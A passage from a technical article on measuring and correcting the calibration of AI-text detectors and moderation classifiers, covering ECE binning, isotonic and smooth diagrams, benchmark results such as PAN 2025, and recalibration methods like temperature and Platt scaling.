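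Simulation can also estimate the ECE that a perfectly calibrated detector with the same scores and bins would get by chance. The evaluator randomly labels each text "AI" with probability equal to its score, calculates the ECE from these simulated labels, and averages the result over many repetitions. For the 1,000 texts in the first table, the average is about 0.016, so most of the measured 0.072 reflects miscalibration rather than chance.

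ECE has no standard choice of bins. Roelofs and colleagues describe 15 as the most common number, and other researchers use eight or ten. This makes ECE values from different papers hard to compare, even when the test texts are the same. ECE is still by far the most common measure of calibration, according to *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024).

### Scores near 0 and 1

Calibration is harder to measure for detectors because most of their scores lie very close to 0 or 1. Suppose a detector scores 480 texts below 0.01, 480 above 0.99, and only 40 in between. With ten bins of equal width, the middle bins get about five texts each. Even if the detector is calibrated, a bin of five texts scored 0.5 has an expected gap of 0.19 between the score and the observed fraction of AI texts, so the middle of the diagram zigzags by chance. These gaps barely affect the ECE, since each bin has a weight of about 0.5%,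 but a teacher often most needs a reliable probability when the verdict is doubtful.

The end bins contain many texts, but they group together scores that imply very different chances of error. A bin from 0.9 to 1 includes texts scored 0.91, 0.99 and 0.9999, which imply chances of a human author of about one in 11, one in 100 and one in 10,000. If the detector gives 0.999 to texts that are AI-written 99% of the time, the calibration gap is only 0.009, even though false accusations are ten times as common as the score implies.

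The earlier detector that gives only zeros and ones and misclassifies 1% of texts has an infinite log loss, but its ECE equals its error rate, 0.01, which looks excellent. A low ECE on an easy benchmark may therefore show little more than that the detector made few mistakes there.

The very small ECEs in some papers call for caution. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) tested two simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa, on four parts of the DetectRL benchmark. ECEs were 0.000 to 0.010 for the simple classifiers and 0.002 to 0.033 for RoBERTa. Values this low rule out large errors across many texts, but not a tenfold error in the odds when the predicted probability is close to 1.

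*SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) reports calibration for three detectors of AI-written passages in mathematical papers. One takes the LaTeX source code as input, one the text extracted from the PDF, and one an image of the page. The researchers divided the scores into eight ranges and weighted the AI and human passages to count equally, so their diagrams describe a balanced mix. On passages like those used in training, ECE was 0.017 for the LaTeX detector, 0.022 for the text detector and 0.007 for the image detector. The test sets contain over 40,000 passages, so chance probably explains little of the differences between detectors.

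To check a score of 0.999 directly takes a great many texts. If an evaluator finds no human-written texts among 300 with that score, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 1%, which is no better than a score of 0.99 would promise. Bringing the limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 texts without an error, because

$$(1-0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.05.$$

All 3,000 texts must have scores around 0.999, so the full test set has to be larger. One human-written or mislabelled text among them raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 0.16%. If the true error rate is exactly 0.1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 3,000 texts is only 5%, so this test would usually fail to confirm a detector's 0.999 scores even when they are accurate.

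Huang and colleagues faced the same problem when setting thresholds. They wanted false-positive rates as low as 0.01%, so they collected about 350,000 human-written passages for each detector. At that rate, only about 35 of those passages score above the threshold. A developer with a few thousand test texts can't verify a displayed "99.99%" and would do better to show "over 99%".

### Better bins and corrected estimates

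The simplest remedy for empty bins is to give each bin the same number of texts. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins consistently had less bias than equal-width ones. They also proposed ECE-sweep, a method for choosing the number of bins. It starts with two equal-count bins and adds more as long as the observed share never falls from one bin to the next.

Bins with equal counts help less in the middle of a detector's scale. If the 1,000 texts above are split into ten bins of 100, four bins lie entirely below 0.01 and four entirely above 0.99. The other two bins mix the 40 doubtful texts with 160 that have extreme scores. The diagram then shows more detail at the ends but almost none in the middle, so an evaluator who cares about doubtful texts has to collect more of them.

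Bias correction deals with the gaps that chance creates. It is easiest to see with squared gaps. The squared gap in a bin overstates the true one by the variance of the observed share, which the evaluator can estimate and subtract:

$$(\bar y_m-\bar p_m)^2-\frac{\bar y_m(1-\bar y_m)}{n_m-1}.$$

If 28 of 50 texts scored 0.5 are AI-written, the squared gap is 0.0036. Subtracting the correction of 0.0050 gives −0.0014, so the bin provides no evidence of miscalibration. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, an estimator of this kind had less bias than ECE-sweep for perfectly calibrated models, but more for models with realistic errors. Both had less bias than the usual ECE, though neither detects errors that cancel within a bin.

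### Isotonic diagrams

In 2020, Dimitriadis and colleagues showed how sensitive ordinary reliability diagrams can be to the number of bins. They used 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, and drew the diagram for one forecasting method with nine, ten and eleven equal-width bins. The three diagrams look drastically different, and the one with ten bins has a sharp spike near 0.25, which they attribute to a bin with few forecasts.

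Their alternative derives the bins from the data, assuming that the share of positive cases never falls as the score rises. For a detector, the method sorts the texts by score and starts with each text in its own bin, where the share of AI text is 0 or 1. Whenever a bin has a higher share than the next one up, it merges the two, until the shares never fall as the score rises. The diagram plots the same non-decreasing remapping of scores that gives the convex hull of the ROC curve.

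This method doesn't require choosing a number of bins, so two evaluators with the same data get the same diagram. It also reveals the hidden error between 0.8 and 0.9, because it separates texts scored 0.82 from those scored 0.88. In simulations with several score distributions, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that it estimated the true frequencies more accurately than binning at every sample size.

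Instead of ECE, they report the calibration error estimated with this remapping, as in their later comparison of solar flare forecasts. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' rain forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, of which 0.066 was miscalibration. Always forecasting the overall frequency of rain would have scored better, at 0.244. Without the miscalibration, the Centre's forecasts would have scored 0.200 and beaten that constant forecast.

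A reliability diagram can include two kinds of uncertainty band. A consistency band surrounds the diagonal and shows how far a calibrated forecaster's curve would deviate from it by chance. A confidence band surrounds the estimated curve and shows where the true frequencies plausibly lie. Both assume that the cases are independent. Detector test sets often break this assumption by including several passages from one author or document, which probably makes the bands too narrow.

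An isotonic diagram assumes that the share of AI texts never falls as the score rises, which may not be true for some detectors. Roelofs and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable for networks trained on log loss, but a zero-shot statistic isn't trained that way. When Binoculars had an AUC of 0.40 on scientific abstracts, it tended to score human texts higher than AI texts. The diagram would flatten much of that pattern into horizontal lines, so the scores would seem to carry little information when they actually point the wrong way. It also can't make up for missing data at the extremes. If the highest-scoring human text has a score of 0.998, the diagram shows an AI share of exactly 1 above that score, whether 20 texts or 20,000 fall there.

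### Smooth calibration error

Błasiok and Nakkiran address a different fault, which is that a tiny change in the scores can change ECE greatly. Suppose half of the texts are AI-written and a detector gives every text 0.5, so its ECE is zero. Now suppose it gives AI-written texts 0.501 and human-written texts 0.499 instead. Each score has moved by only 0.001, but if a bin boundary lies at 0.5, the ECE rises to 0.499. If a single bin covers both scores, the ECE stays at zero.

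Their smooth ECE replaces bins with a sliding weighted average. Each text contributes its error, $y_i-p_i$, to the whole neighbourhood of its score, with a weight $K_\sigma$ that fades with distance according to a bell curve of width $\sigma$. The measure adds up the size of the averaged error along the scale:

$$\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_\sigma(t,p_i)\,(y_i-p_i)\right|dt.$$

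A wider curve never gives a larger result, so exactly one width satisfies $\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma=\sigma$, and they report that value. For the detector with scores of 0.499 and 0.501, it is about 0.02. They proved that the value always lies between $D/2$ and $2\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the smallest average distance the scores would have to move to become calibrated.

Smooth ECE is useful, but it measures something different from the calibration error in log loss. The detector with scores of 0.499 and 0.501 separates the two classes perfectly, and an ideal remapping would cut its log loss from 0.69 to zero. Its smooth ECE correctly shows that its probabilities are almost calibrated as they stand, but not how much better they could be. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) similarly criticizes smooth diagrams for not showing sharpness, which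 made it harder to compare two recalibration methods.

The width still matters in practice. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, fixes it at 0.05 so that the results are comparable with ordinary ECE. At that width, scores of 0.99 and 0.999 are nearly the same point. For applications where errors near 0 and 1 matter most, Błasiok and Nakkiran describe a version that smooths the logits, which are 2.3 apart for those two scores. That version seems better suited to AI-text detectors. They also advise against smoothing when a forecaster uses only a few distinct values, such as multiples of 10%, since each value can then have its own bin.

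*Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) examines which width of bin or kernel is best and proposes a plot that uses neither bins nor kernels. The evaluator sorts the texts by score and plots the running total of $y_i-p_i$. Where the detector is calibrated, the line stays roughly level. A steady climb means the scores in that range are too low, and a steady fall means they are too high.

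### A low ECE with almost no discrimination

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) gives a real example of ECE and AUC pointing in opposite directions. It benchmarks hallucination detectors, which score how likely a language model's answer is to be false or unsupported. Four small models each answered 50 questions from each of three datasets, and six methods scored the 600 answers. The benchmark calculates ECE with ten bins.

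| Method | How it scores an answer | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | The model rates its own claims | 0.688 | 0.390 |
| Self-consistency | Disagreement among five sampled answers | 0.638 | 0.372 |
| Entailment | Whether the evidence supports the claims | 0.584 | 0.368 |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of meanings among five answers | 0.527 | 0.083 |
| Judge | A language model checks the claims | 0.510 | 0.392 |
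| Retrieval | Checks claims against retrieved documents | 0.454 | 0.510 |

The ECE doesn't support Cherif's conclusion that semantic entropy has the most trustworthy probabilities and may be more useful than self-evaluation where decisions depend on the size of the risk. About 56.5% of the answers were hallucinations, so scoring every answer 0.565 would give an ECE of zero and an AUC of 0.5. Semantic entropy has a higher ECE than this constant score, and its AUC is only about one standard error above chance. To get a low ECE with so little discrimination, its scores must mostly lie near the overall hallucination rate.

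Self-consistency shows the opposite pattern to semantic entropy. Most of its scores were between 0.05 and 0.20, where 39% to 69% of the answers were hallucinations. The scores are far too low, which is closer to a one-sided shift than to underconfidence, Cherif's term for it. They still help rank the answers, since the eighth with the highest scores had a hallucination rate of 73%, compared with 36% for the eighth with the lowest. Remapping the scores could therefore produce usable probabilities, whereas no remapping could do much for semantic entropy.

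The reported figures also depend on a correction to the scores from semantic entropy, the judge and retrieval. Cherif found that these methods tended to score correct answers slightly higher than hallucinations, and replaced each score $s$ with $1-s$. This reverses the order of the scores, which is why it turns an AUC of 0.473 into 0.527. It also changes calibration unless the errors happen to be symmetrical. For example, replacing a constant score of 0.565 with 0.435 raises the ECE from 0 to 0.13. Cherif wrongly describes the replacement as having no effect on order or calibration.

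For retrieval, the correction seems to have made both measures worse. Its AUC was 0.454 after the reversal, so it was 0.546 before. Cherif reports that retrieval gave nearly every answer a score of about 0.94, so its original ECE would have been around 0.375. After the reversal, the scores are about 0.06 and the ECE should be around 0.505, close to the reported 0.510. Cherif also chose the direction using the same 600 answers used for the results, so the corrected figures don't show how the methods would do on new answers.

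Pooling the three datasets causes a further problem because their hallucination rates differ widely (93%, 74% and 2.5%). A score of 0.565 is calibrated for the pool but badly wrong for each dataset. Pooling also makes a crude method look good. Giving each answer its dataset's hallucination rate, without reading the answer, would have an ECE of zero and an AUC of 0.91 on these 600 answers, better than all six methods on both measures.

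## Detectors with high AUC and poor probabilities: the measurements

To show that a real detector ranks texts well but gives poor probabilities, we need both its AUC and a proper score on the same texts. *Detecting the Machine*, a March 2026 benchmark, reports AUC, Brier score and log loss for twelve trained detectors, along with the average score each gave to human texts and to AI texts.

The benchmark uses two collections of human and AI answers to questions. HC3 pairs human answers with ChatGPT answers on topics that include finance and medicine. ELI5 takes its questions and human answers from the Reddit forum "explain like I'm five", and the researchers generated the AI answers with Mistral-7B, a small open model. They matched each human answer with an AI answer within 20% of its length, so that detectors couldn't rely on word count. They trained each detector on one collection and tested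 it on both. The test sets have 9,242 texts for HC3 and 5,716 for ELI5, half of them AI-written.

Five of the detectors are fine-tuned encoders, and one is a small convolutional network that detects short word patterns. The other six are simpler classifiers that use measured features of the text. Three of them use 22 features, such as sentence length and punctuation, and the other three, including an XGBoost model, use more than 60.

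### On familiar text

The table covers seven detectors that the researchers trained and tested on HC3. The last column gives the highest log loss a calibrated detector could have with the same error rate $e$ at a threshold of 0.5, which is the entropy $-e\ln e-(1-e)\ln(1-e)$. A calibrated detector reaches this maximum when it is equally confident about every text. Any variation in confidence lowers its average log loss, because entropy is a concave function.

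| Detector | AUC | Brier score | Log loss | Error rate | Ceiling if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, long list | 0.9996 | 0.006 | 0.023 | 0.7% | 0.043 |
| Convolutional network | 0.9995 | 0.007 | 0.026 | 0.8% | 0.049 |
| RoBERTa | 0.9994 | 0.030 | 0.220 | 3.2% | 0.142 |
| ELECTRA | 0.997 | 0.130 | 0.866 | 13.6% | 0.398 |
| DistilBERT | 0.997 | 0.046 | 0.270 | 5.0% | 0.198 |
| BERT | 0.995 | 0.091 | 0.575 | 9.6% | 0.316 |
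| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.991 | 0.110 | 0.980 | 11.1% | 0.349 |

XGBoost and RoBERTa differ by 0.0002 in AUC, but RoBERTa's log loss is nearly ten times as high. When the researchers trained and tested on ELI5 instead, RoBERTa had the higher AUC (0.9998 against 0.997) but still had about three times XGBoost's log loss.

ELECTRA has an AUC of 0.997, but its log loss is worse than the 0.693 it would get by always answering 0.5. Its Brier score is 0.130, well below the 0.25 for that constant answer. The two measures differ because ELECTRA's errors were very confident, and log loss penalizes confident errors more heavily. If the 13.6% of texts it misclassified account for all of its log loss, their average loss is about 6.4, roughly the loss from giving a human-written text a 0.998 probability of being AI-generated.

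Nearly all of those errors must have been on human texts. The AI texts scored 0.9996 on average, so ELECTRA can have missed very few of them, while the human texts averaged 0.27. Since human texts make up half of the test set, ELECTRA flagged about 27% of them as AI. When it called a text AI, it typically gave less than a 1% chance that a person had written it, but people had written about a fifth of those texts.

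Most of ELECTRA's log loss is calibration error. An AUC of 0.9972 guarantees that some threshold would flag at most 5.3% of the human texts and at least 94.7% of the AI texts. Assigning each text the true frequency of AI texts on its side of that threshold would reduce the log loss to 0.21 or less. So at least 0.66 of the 0.866 log loss comes from the scale of the scores rather than their ranking of the texts.

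All five encoders exceed the ceiling on their own collection, whether HC3 or ELI5, though ELECTRA and DistilBERT do so only narrowly on ELI5. The convolutional network and the three classifiers with the long feature list stay below it on both. The tables have no error rates for the other three classifiers. A detector well above the ceiling can't be calibrated, though staying below it doesn't prove calibration.

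Why the encoders did so badly on familiar text is unclear, and the researchers didn't test any explanation. Each encoder went through its training texts only once, so repetition can't be the reason. It is also odd that training on log loss left the fault in place, since lowering all the logits by a constant would have repaired much of it. A mismatch between how the software processed texts in training and in testing would fit the figures, but that is a guess. The researchers say they selected models by AUC, which would not have revealed the fault, but their appendix describes keeping the final weights in every case, so AUC may have played no part. The tables also show only one result per detector, with no spread over repeated training runs, so another run of ELECTRA might look quite different.

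### On the other collection

The next table shows what happened when detectors trained on HC3 had to judge ELI5.

| Detector | AUC | Brier score | Log loss | Mean score, human texts | Mean score, AI texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.974 | 0.193 | 1.44 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| ELECTRA | 0.960 | 0.145 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| DistilBERT | 0.958 | 0.109 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.876 | 0.425 | 4.05 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
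| XGBoost, long list | 0.863 | 0.227 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Random forest, long list | 0.856 | 0.177 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Random forest, short list | 0.783 | 0.192 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.61 |

DeBERTa gave human texts an average score of 0.85. It misclassified 43% of all texts, almost all of them human, and each error had a log loss of about 9.5, roughly the loss from scoring a human text at 0.9999. Its AUC of 0.876 would look respectable in a results table, but it doesn't show that the detector would flag the work of about 85% of human writers as AI-written. The researchers noticed this case and called the scores "well-ordered but poorly calibrated".

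They attribute it to overfitting to the formal style of HC3. That seems doubtful, because more than two-thirds of the HC3 pairs come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5. The human texts should therefore have been fairly similar to the training data, yet their average score rose from 0.22 to 0.85. A difference in formatting between the two collections could also be the cause, but nobody has tested either explanation.

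The random forest with the short list has the lowest AUC in the table and the second-lowest log loss. RoBERTa ranks texts far better, but its log loss is two and a half times as high. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.1922 for the forest and 0.1926 for RoBERTa. Averaging over many trees probably kept the forest's scores away from 0 and 1.

Across all twelve detectors, RoBERTa came first by AUC and eleventh by log loss. The rank correlation between the two orderings, which would be 1 if they agreed completely and −1 if one reversed the other, was −0.43, so detectors with better AUC tended to have worse log loss. In the other direction, with detectors trained on ELI5 and tested on HC3, the correlation was about 0.7, and RoBERTa beat the short-list forest on both measures. With twelve detectors, chance could account for much of either correlation.

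High AUCs came with poor probabilities in both directions. Each of the twelve detectors was tested on the other collection once in each direction, for 24 tests in total. In only seven of them was the log loss lower than it would have been for always answering 0.5. Nine of the 24 tests had an AUC above 0.9, and two of those nine had a log loss below that baseline.

Someone who has to use the scores unadjusted is better off with the forest than with RoBERTa. But by the same argument as for ELECTRA, RoBERTa's AUC of 0.974 guarantees that an ideal remapping of its scores would reduce its log loss on these texts to about 0.44 or less, which is below the forest's unadjusted log loss. Finding that remapping would require labelled texts from the new collection.

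The detectors erred in different directions. The encoders in the table still gave AI texts high scores, but RoBERTa and DeBERTa gave many human texts high scores too. XGBoost's average score stayed low for human texts, at 0.07, but fell from 0.99 to 0.50 for AI texts. A teacher checking such texts therefore has reason to distrust RoBERTa's high scores and XGBoost's low ones. Log loss doesn't show the direction of the errors, so it is useful to publish the average score for each class beside it.

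In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same failure in a fine-tuned RoBERTa. They trained it on nine of the ten kinds of text in the MAGE benchmark, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this for each kind. The scores of the 10,000 test texts clustered near 0 and 1, with many human texts near 1, the AI end. The paper plots the scores but doesn't report log loss, which would be high with so many human texts scored near 1. The researchers also tested detectors on benchmarks they weren't trained on, and one had an AUC of 0.920 but caught only 4.2% of AI texts at an FPR of 1%.

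The commercial detector Pangram 4 was too cautious when Huang and colleagues tested it on mathematical proofs, an unfamiliar kind of text that Pangram leaves out of its own evaluation. Pangram's labels caught 36.3% of proofs by leading models when the detector was given the LaTeX source. When the researchers instead set a threshold on Pangram's underlying score for a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 87.5%. On text extracted from PDFs, the same change raised the detection rate from 32.4% to 65.6%. Part of the gain comes from accepting more false positives than Pangram does, and the new threshold depends on about three of 3,000 human passages. Still, the score evidently separated human proofs from AI ones much better than the labels did.

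### Choosing a scale by AUC

*Detecting the Machine* also tested detectors based on perplexity. It computed each text's perplexity under five older language models, tried four ways of converting it to a score between 0 and 1, and kept the one with the highest AUC. One way used the text's rank among all the test texts, and another rescaled the perplexities linearly to run from 0 to 1. AUC is not a valid basis for this choice, because all four conversions keep the texts in the same order and their AUCs could differ only through ties.

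The rank came out ahead in nine of the ten combinations of model and collection, with Brier scores from 0.118 to 0.138. Linear stretching came out ahead in the tenth. That combination's AUC was 0.897, similar to the others, but human texts scored 0.958 on average and AI texts 0.986. The Brier score was 0.460, nearly twice that of always answering 0.5. The rank is also flawed as a probability because it depends on which other texts are in the batch, so half of the texts always score above 0.5, even if humans wrote them all.

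When scores are all close to 1, AUC can also change without a visible change in the probabilities. The researchers had a small language model lightly rewrite 200 AI texts from each collection to see whether that would disguise them. They conclude that light rewriting makes AI text easier to detect. On HC3, ELECTRA's AUC rose from 0.942 to 0.965, but its Brier score stayed at 0.1958. On ELI5, DeBERTa's AUC rose from 0.525 to 0.594, but its Brier score stayed at 0.4232 because the AI texts' average score rose only from 0.9999 to 1.0000. A product that shows whole percentages would display both averages as "100%".

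### The PAN 2025 contest

In 2025, 24 teams entered programs in a contest run by PAN, a long-running series of contests in text forensics. Each program gave every text a score from 0 to 1, where anything above 0.5 meant AI and exactly 0.5 meant undecided. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, ranked the entries by the average of five measures, including AUC and 1 minus the Brier score, so that higher is better for both.

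The table lists some of the entries on the leaderboard in PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025* (2025), under the names used there. The last row shows what a program would have scored by answering 0.85 every time.

| Entry | AUC | 1 − Brier score | FPR | Share of AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mdok (the winner) | 0.995 | 0.984 | 0.006 | 0.018 |
| modernbert | 0.962 | 0.891 | 0.005 | 0.120 |
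| watery-bag | 0.899 | 0.898 | 0.035 | 0.107 |
| connected-svn | 0.864 | 0.827 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| persistent-strut | 0.830 | 0.863 | 0.234 | 0.116 |
| chromatic-fruit | 0.734 | 0.694 | 0.157 | 0.298 |
| deafening-template | 0.591 | 0.826 | 0.729 | 0.057 |
| Always 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.871 | 1 | 0 |

The entry connected-svn, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, scored every human text above 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would have labelled all of them AI-written. Yet its AUC of 0.864 is higher than persistent-strut's, and a higher threshold would have made it a usable detector. It is a real counterpart to detector B from the ten-text example. The organisers don't discuss why its scores for human texts were so high.

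connected-svn's Brier result of 0.827 looks surprisingly good for a program with an FPR of 100% because most of the texts were AI-written. The test set had 3,801 AI texts and 1,569 human ones. The organisers also calculated each measure separately for eleven subsets, four of which contain only AI texts, and averaged the results. On average, 85% of the texts in a subset are AI-written. A program that answered 1 every time would therefore have scored 0.848, which is higher than connected-svn's result. A constant answer of 0.85 would have scored 0.871, higher than the scores of eight of the 24 teams. A constant answer has no such advantage under AUC, which the organisers had to leave out for the four AI-only subsets because it is undefined there.

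The mix of human and AI texts also explains why deafening-template has a much better Brier score than chromatic-fruit, even though its AUC is only 0.591, not far above guessing, and chromatic-fruit's is 0.734. Deafening-template called most texts AI, and most texts were AI. On a set of mostly human essays, chromatic-fruit would probably have the better Brier score.

Among the stronger entries, modernbert has an AUC 0.06 higher than watery-bag's but a slightly worse Brier score. Modernbert flagged almost no human texts but missed 12% of the AI texts, so its scores were apparently too low for AI texts near the decision boundary.

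Seven of the 24 entries, including watery-bag, may not contain probabilities. Their Brier results equal their accuracy to three decimal places. The rules allowed programs to answer only 0 or 1, and the two results match for a program that does so, because each error adds exactly 1 to the total squared error and each correct answer adds 0.

A detector with a high AUC can also give scores that are too close to 0.5. One of the organisers' baselines, a simple classifier based on word frequencies, had an AUC of 0.996 on the validation texts. It misclassified at most 2.6% of them, but its Brier score was 0.049. A calibrated detector's Brier score can't exceed its error rate, since $p(1-p)$ is never larger than the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. So the baseline must have given many correctly classified texts scores well short of 0 or 1.

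Scoring detectors on their probabilities seems to influence what teams build. PAN kept the Brier score for 2026, and *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* describes adding a calibration step to one detector for that reason.

### Better results, and what they were tested on

Fine-tuned detectors can be well calibrated. The clearest examples are the two classifiers that use a language model's internal activations. Their ECEs on DetectRL were at most 0.010, and the RoBERTa in the same comparison did nearly as well on three of the four parts. That RoBERTa trained for two epochs on only 1,500 texts per part, so fine-tuning doesn't inevitably cause the calibration problems that the encoders had in *Detecting the Machine*.

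These tests were very easy, though. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* reports AUCs of at least 0.9994 for all three detectors on those parts, with 500 test texts each. The low ECEs may therefore reflect little more than how few mistakes the detectors made. The researchers also call the analysis small-scale.

They also tested the detectors on kinds of text absent from training, but reported only AUC there, so it is unknown whether the probabilities held up as well as the ranking. Depending on the kind of text, RoBERTa's average AUC fell to between 0.78 and 0.91, while that of the better simple classifier stayed between 0.94 and 0.99. The simple classifier's score is a projection, which can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The researchers don't explain how they converted it to a probability for the calibration test, so it is also unclear what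 users would see.

The ensemble whose curve lay closer to the diagonal than RoBERTa's was tested on some unfamiliar text. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* describes training RoBERTa on text from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, then testing on text from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus and on paraphrased machine text. The human test texts were paragraphs from scientific papers that were new to the detectors, but the training set had included abstracts from the same archive, so the human text was only partly unfamiliar. The ensemble had an AUC of 0.978 and an FPR of 5.8% on scientific articles, compared with 0.945 and 8.9% for RoBERTa alone.

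The better calibration may come largely from averaging. The ensemble's score is a weighted mean of RoBERTa's score, a statistic similar to DetectGPT's that the researchers had mapped to a probability, and a random forest's score, with weights of about 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. If RoBERTa gives a human text 1 and the other two give it 0.5, the ensemble gives it 0.775, so one overconfident component can't produce an extreme score on its own. If all three components were already calibrated, the same averaging would make the ensemble underconfident. The researchers chose the weights to classify well. They published the reliability diagram without an ECE, Brier score or log loss, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

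### Moderation classifiers

The same separation of ranking and calibration appears in guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to judge whether a user's prompt or a chatbot's response is harmful. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the ECE of nine guard models' confidence in their verdicts on twelve benchmarks. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% for responses, from MD-Judge. WildGuard's ECE was 5.0% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another. Several models gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence.

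Liu and colleagues' most striking example is WildGuard on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. It classified them well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. If both figures describe the same prompts, most of that ECE comes from underconfidence, although they present overconfidence as the general problem. An F1 of 92.8% implies an error rate of at most about 13%, and overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the error rate. At least 21 of the 34.9 points must therefore come from verdicts that were right more often than WildGuard's confidence implied.

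The gap between ranking and calibration persists in newer guard models tested in 2026. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) introduces LLaDA-Guard, which had an average ECE of 0.0875, the lowest in its comparison. Qwen3Guard ranked harmful texts well, judging by the area under its precision-recall curve, but it had a substantially higher ECE and made more errors with over 90% confidence. Confident errors are worth counting separately for AI-text detectors too, because those are the errors that lead to accusations.

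*Safety-Flag* (2026) compares general-purpose language models as moderators. ECE ranged from 0.127 for OLMo-2-7B to 0.368 for Llama-3.1-8B, but OLMo also missed more harmful texts than any other model. The researchers also calculated ECE separately for each class, and Llama had 0.030 on harmful texts and 0.730 on harmless ones. Those two figures show that Llama flagged far too much, but they aren't calibration errors in the usual sense. Even a perfectly calibrated moderator gives some harmless texts a score of 0.3, and every such score looks too high when ECE is calculated only on texts that are harmless.

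A guard model can also have good probabilities before any recalibration. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard that outputs only a label had an ECE of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. A guard that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. The reasoning had in effect already settled the verdict, so the probability of the verdict word carried little information about how doubtful the case was. With so many tied scores, there was little room to adjust the threshold, and at an FPR of 1% the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

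## Recalibration: turning scores into probabilities

Recalibration uses held-out texts with known labels to fit a function that turns a trained detector's scores into better probabilities. Because it only remaps the scores, it can remove calibration error but not refinement error.

The table lists four standard methods. The detector's score is $s$ and its logit is $z=\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$. The second column gives the recalibrated logit, which the sigmoid turns back into a probability.

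| Method | New logit | Fitted numbers | Effect on ranking | Faults it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | $z/T$ | 1 | none | scores too extreme or too timid, equally on both sides of 0.5 |
| Platt scaling | $az+b$ | 2 | none if $a>0$ | the same, and scores that are all too high or all too low |
| Beta calibration | $a\ln s-b\ln(1-s)+c$ | 3 | none if $a,b>0$ | the same, and different exaggeration at the two ends |
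| Isotonic regression | any non-decreasing step function | one per step | creates ties | any distortion that keeps the order |

Temperature scaling with $T=2$ halves every logit, so a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91. At any temperature, a score of 0.5 stays the same and no other score crosses it, so classifications at a threshold of 0.5 never change. scikit-learn's guide *Probability calibration* presents this as a reassurance, since accuracy can't fall. It also means that no temperature could have fixed connected-svn, the PAN 2025 entry that scored every human text above 0.5. Platt scaling could have, because its intercept $b$ shifts all the logits up or down by the same amount.

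Counting the same evidence more than once can produce the kind of overconfidence that temperature scaling corrects. *Beta calibration* (Kull, Silva Filho and Flach, 2017) gives the example of naive Bayes, a classifier that treats its features as independent. If it receives $k$ copies of one calibrated feature, it multiplies the logit by $k$, and dividing by $k$ corrects this exactly. With two copies, a probability of 0.80 becomes 0.94.

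### Logits or percentages

John Platt designed his method for support vector machines, whose raw output can be any number. Applying his formula, $\sigma(as+b)$, directly to a score $s$ between 0 and 1 is a common mistake. Kull and colleagues point out that no choice of $a$ and $b$ leaves every such score unchanged, so the method will miscalibrate a detector that is already calibrated. If such a detector's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best fit turns 0.01 into about 0.07 and 0.99 into about 0.93. Using logits as the input avoids this problem, because $a=1$ and $b=0$ then leave every score unchanged. Anyone who has only a detector's percentages should convert them to logits first.

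Beta calibration extends Platt scaling on logits, which is the special case $a=b$. When the two differ, $a$ mainly controls the low scores and $b$ the high ones. With $a=1$, $b=0.5$ and $c=0$, a score of 0.001 stays at 0.001 but 0.999 drops to 0.97. This might suit a detector like the RoBERTa network trained on HC3 and tested on ELI5, which gave high scores to many human texts as well as to the AI ones. Beta calibration can be fitted with an ordinary logistic regression on two inputs, $\ln s$ and $-\ln(1-s)$. The fit could return a negative $a$ or $b$, which would change the ranking, though this never happened in experiments by Kull and colleagues.

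Those experiments used 41 general-purpose datasets, none of them about AI text. Beta calibration beat Platt scaling for naive Bayes and for AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers. Some of the advantage may come from beta calibration's use of logarithms rather than its third parameter, since the comparison applied Platt scaling to the raw scores.

### A small fit

Suppose a detector gives only three scores, each to 100 held-out texts. All three are far too high.

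| Score | Logit | AI-written | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 6 | 88 of 100 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 0.982 | 4 | 50 of 100 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.881 | 2 | 12 of 100 | 0.56 | 0.12 |

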